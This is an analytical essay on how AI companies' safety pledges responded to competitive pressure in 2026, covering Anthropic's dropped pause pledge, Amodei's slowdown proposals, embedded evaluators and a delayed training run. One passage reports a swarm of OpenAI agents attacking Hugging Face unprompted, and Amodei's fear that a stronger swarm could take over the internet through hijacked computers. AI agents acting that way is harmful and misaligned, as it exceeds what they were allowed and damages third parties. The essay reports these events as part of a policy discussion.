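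The conditions partly answer this objection. Two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But both could lower their protections to just above those of a third company with no such policy. If OpenAI's protections scored 90 on some scale and a careless rival's scored 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be more protective.

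The main barrier to such a drop is therefore the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Even an honest decision could go wrong, because small increases in risk from several companies can add up. If a careless release has already raised the chance of a disaster to 18%, and four other companies each add one percentage point by relaxing their safeguards, the chance rises to 22%.

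### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, also describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate protections were not in place before Anthropic's models reached the next level. The commitment applied regardless of what rivals did.

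Anthropic dropped its unilateral safety commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

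Anthropic also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. So the company gave up the pledge because of what it expected its rivals to do, before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. Governments had acted slowly, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company might also be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. A report by RAND, a research organisation, described security that could withstand the most capable states as "currently not possible".

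Of these reasons for dropping the pledge, only the argument about rivals explains why pausing might be the wrong response. Unclear tests are a reason to design better ones or leave a wider safety margin. The impossibility of the strongest safeguards looks more like a reason to keep the pledge, since Anthropic had made it for cases where it could not provide the safeguards a model needed.

The new policy includes some promises to delay "highly capable" models, but these depend on what competitors do. Such models could bring about two years of AI progress, measured at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

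| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
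| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. The second promise also lapses if a competitor is merely secretive, because Anthropic would lack strong evidence that the competitor is careful. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

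Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. The blog had called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. That may be right, but such an offer can still be useful in a stag hunt, where each company wants to be cautious only if the others are, because one of them has to show willingness first. The offer also needs a way to check that companies comply, which became the main subject of Anthropic's next proposal.

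### From the July statement to the White House accord

In July 2026, the leading companies issued "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about competitive pressure. The statement did not by itself delay any model. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive went further than the statement.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

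Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thought even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

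1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, though they do not slow the company down. Their checks are useful for the second step because hidden cheating was one reason agreements were harder to sustain in the race models.

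OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, soon promised the same kind of access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks. Elon Musk replied that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan.

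OpenAI's response is a small success for what Amodei calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes how this works in recruitment. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. OpenAI matched another company's safe move, whereas players in the race experiment described earlier tended to answer one unsafe move with another. However, the safe move did not require either company to delay a model.

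It is less clear how much access the evaluators have. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that the companies did not seem to be providing the full employee-like access they had promised, because they had trade secrets to protect. He still thought it was good that they were letting evaluators in.

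The second and third steps depend on governments, and their first responses were discouraging. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Mark Zuckerberg argued that customers already reject unsafe products, which implies that an agreed slowdown is unnecessary. However, Amodei notes that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence later recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

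### The delayed training run

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The main purpose of the delay was to gain time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend), according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

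Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had also begun to require staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computers with tightly restricted access. Small-scale research continued during the delay, and Anthropic said it would wait longer if its protections were not good enough by January.

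The table compares these measures with the earlier ones.

| Measure (2026) | Form | Cost to the company | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back its Mythos model, February to June | Unilateral | Probably much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | The release date, but not when the model was ready |
| Anthropic offers to slow down if every rival does, June | Conditional | Nothing unless rivals agree | Whether rivals have agreed |
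| "Pacing the Frontier" statement, July | Joint | Nothing from signing alone | Who signed |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators, from September | Unilateral | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets | Whatever the evaluators may see and publish |
| OpenAI promises the same, September | Unilateral, following Anthropic | The same, once evaluators start work | The same |
| White House accord, September | Joint and voluntary | Depends on what each company then does | Little without evaluators |
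| Anthropic delays pretraining, November to January | Unilateral | At least six weeks on one model | Very little, because both dates are private |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Unilateral trial | Two weeks of the new model's help | Nothing without evaluators |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models, November | Unilateral | Delayed sales | Whether it has released them |

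Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic in October, six weeks brings about as much progress as three months did before October 2025. The delay lost less progress than that, because research continued and a training run that starts later can use what researchers learn in the meantime.

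Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its protections are good enough. The post also gives the best reason to believe the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in its stock-market listing filing, where a false statement would have carried legal risk. The filing said the company had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

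The delay did not hold up the products Anthropic was about to sell. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing. The pause on general releases, which will last until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse, could cost it more than the delay in the short run.

The 14-day wait sets research back much less than the delay does. Suppose a new model would raise the speed of Anthropic's research from 1.7 times its old rate to 1.9 times. If the company used the previous model for 14 more days, it would lose 2.8 days of progress at the old rate, which it could make up in about a day and a half with the new model. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. On the same assumptions, the company would lose about nine and a half days of work per model with a 90-day wait. If a company finished a new frontier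 model every three months, each model would also be almost out of date before it could help build another.

A wait can be useful without slowing a company much, because it gives people time to study a model before the company uses it to help build the next one. But Anthropic's rule exempts safety research, and the company decides which research counts as safety research. An evaluator would need to know what staff were using the new model for, as well as when they started.

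The share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Tech Trenches cautions that the rise doesn't measure what investors thought of the delay, because MSCI was adding the company to its global stock indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares.

At least one rival, Google, kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's September essay. Releases show little about training schedules, so Google might also have delayed a training run without outsiders knowing, and Anthropic could not easily tell whether a rival had followed its example.

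### Progress during the call for a slowdown

METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it seems, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had called for a slowdown in a September essay. METR compared roughly the year to October 2026 with the period before, so most of the work it measured came before the essay. Amodei had also given the acceleration as a reason to slow down. The only step Anthropic took alone in September was to admit evaluators, which would not have changed the pace.

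The finding shows that Anthropic sped up a great deal before it began to hold back. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company arranged METR's study earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. This means Anthropic continued even though it had foreseen the acceleration.

METR's estimate also bears on the company's policy, which counts a model as highly capable if it could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but AI accounted for only part of the increase, which suggests a figure just below the threshold. However, METR used a later baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025, when progress had already sped up, so the recent acceleration would be larger if measured against 2018–2024. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared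 to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

If she is right, the promises about competitors already matter. Anthropic would have to delay if it were clearly in the lead, but not if a rival were close behind. McCandlish said on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. To be useful, that analysis would also have to include how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic thinks it is.

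### Why the companies held back

Amodei's first explanation for his call for a slowdown is that timelines had shortened. He wrote that progress had sped up, and he made the call soon afterwards, in September. The AI Futures Project did not move its forecast to 2027 until November, so that change cannot have influenced him. But company leaders saw much of the underlying evidence before outsiders did. The same acceleration could have led Amodei to call for restraint and, once METR had published its estimate, led forecasters to move their dates.

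However, Anthropic began holding Mythos back in February, months before the summer acceleration he describes, and dropped its pledge to pause in the same month. Within a few weeks, the company had become more willing to hold back a model but less willing to promise that it would do so in future. One explanation is that a company gives up less by holding back one model, whose risks and rivals it can see, than by promising to hold back every dangerous model in future. This fits the race models better than the idea that expecting superintelligence sooner simply makes developers more cautious.

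Security incidents are just as plausible a cause. The attack on Hugging Face was the second of Amodei's two reasons, and he urged every company to act as if it had happened to them. Evaluators, better-protected weights and work on alignment are sensible responses to agents that attack targets nobody gave them. Amodei said the training delay did not follow from an incident or a credible concern about one, but earlier incidents could have made the company more cautious.

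The effects of the incidents and the shorter timelines are hard to separate. Amodei worried about the swarm because he expected a far more capable one within a year. The same attack would have been less alarming if he had expected the more capable swarm in 2045. Without the attack, he might have trusted his company's existing safeguards even while expecting such a swarm within a year. The incidents and the shorter timelines came in the same summer, so their order does not show how much each mattered.

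Fear of new laws would explain what the companies did in the autumn better than what they did in the summer. In February, Anthropic had complained that safety was gaining little traction in the federal government, and in September Trump rejected a slowdown. At the end of November, Lotz wrote that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

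Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, and wanted the authorities to be able to stop a company from training or using a dangerous model. He also wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their negligence even if they obeyed the new rules. A company that wanted to avoid all regulation would be unlikely to make these proposals, but they are consistent with supporting moderate regulation to head off a ban.

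Critics see a commercial motive. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules aimed at them and use them to keep others out. He also complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could shut AI down. Alberto notes that some readers took the September essay as marketing before Anthropic's stock-market listing. The essay does say that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Companies already ahead would have the most advantage to preserve.

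The waiting period fits this explanation less well. It would most slow the companies whose models contribute most to their research, and according to METR, Anthropic's models contribute a lot. A company that only wanted to hold back smaller rivals could have asked for expensive paperwork instead. The training delay also gave competitors time to catch up, though perhaps not much.

Reputation is part of Amodei's stated strategy, so an explanation based on reputation does not really conflict with his own. His "race to the top" depends on job candidates and customers noticing what Anthropic does and on other companies copying it. Mowshowitz suspects some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in, which could lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters. He also thinks even the best current practice falls far short, in which case copying it would not make superintelligence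 safe.

Anthropic decided on the training delay before it told the public, and first disclosed it as a risk to investors. This is slight evidence that reputation was not its only motive, since a company that cared only about its reputation would focus on restraint that people can see. But its chief executive publicised the delay soon after the listing, so the company may have expected to get credit for it eventually.

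Competition only partly explains why Anthropic refuses to stop. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on rivals. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined. If Amodei would not, an agreement between all the companies and governments would remove the competitive pressure but not persuade him to stop.

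Outsiders could learn more in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its protections are good enough to begin pretraining. A second postponement while rivals released stronger models would hurt the company more than the first, and would be harder to explain as publicity. If pretraining starts on time, the public will need the evaluators to say whether the protections were ready or the company had grown impatient.
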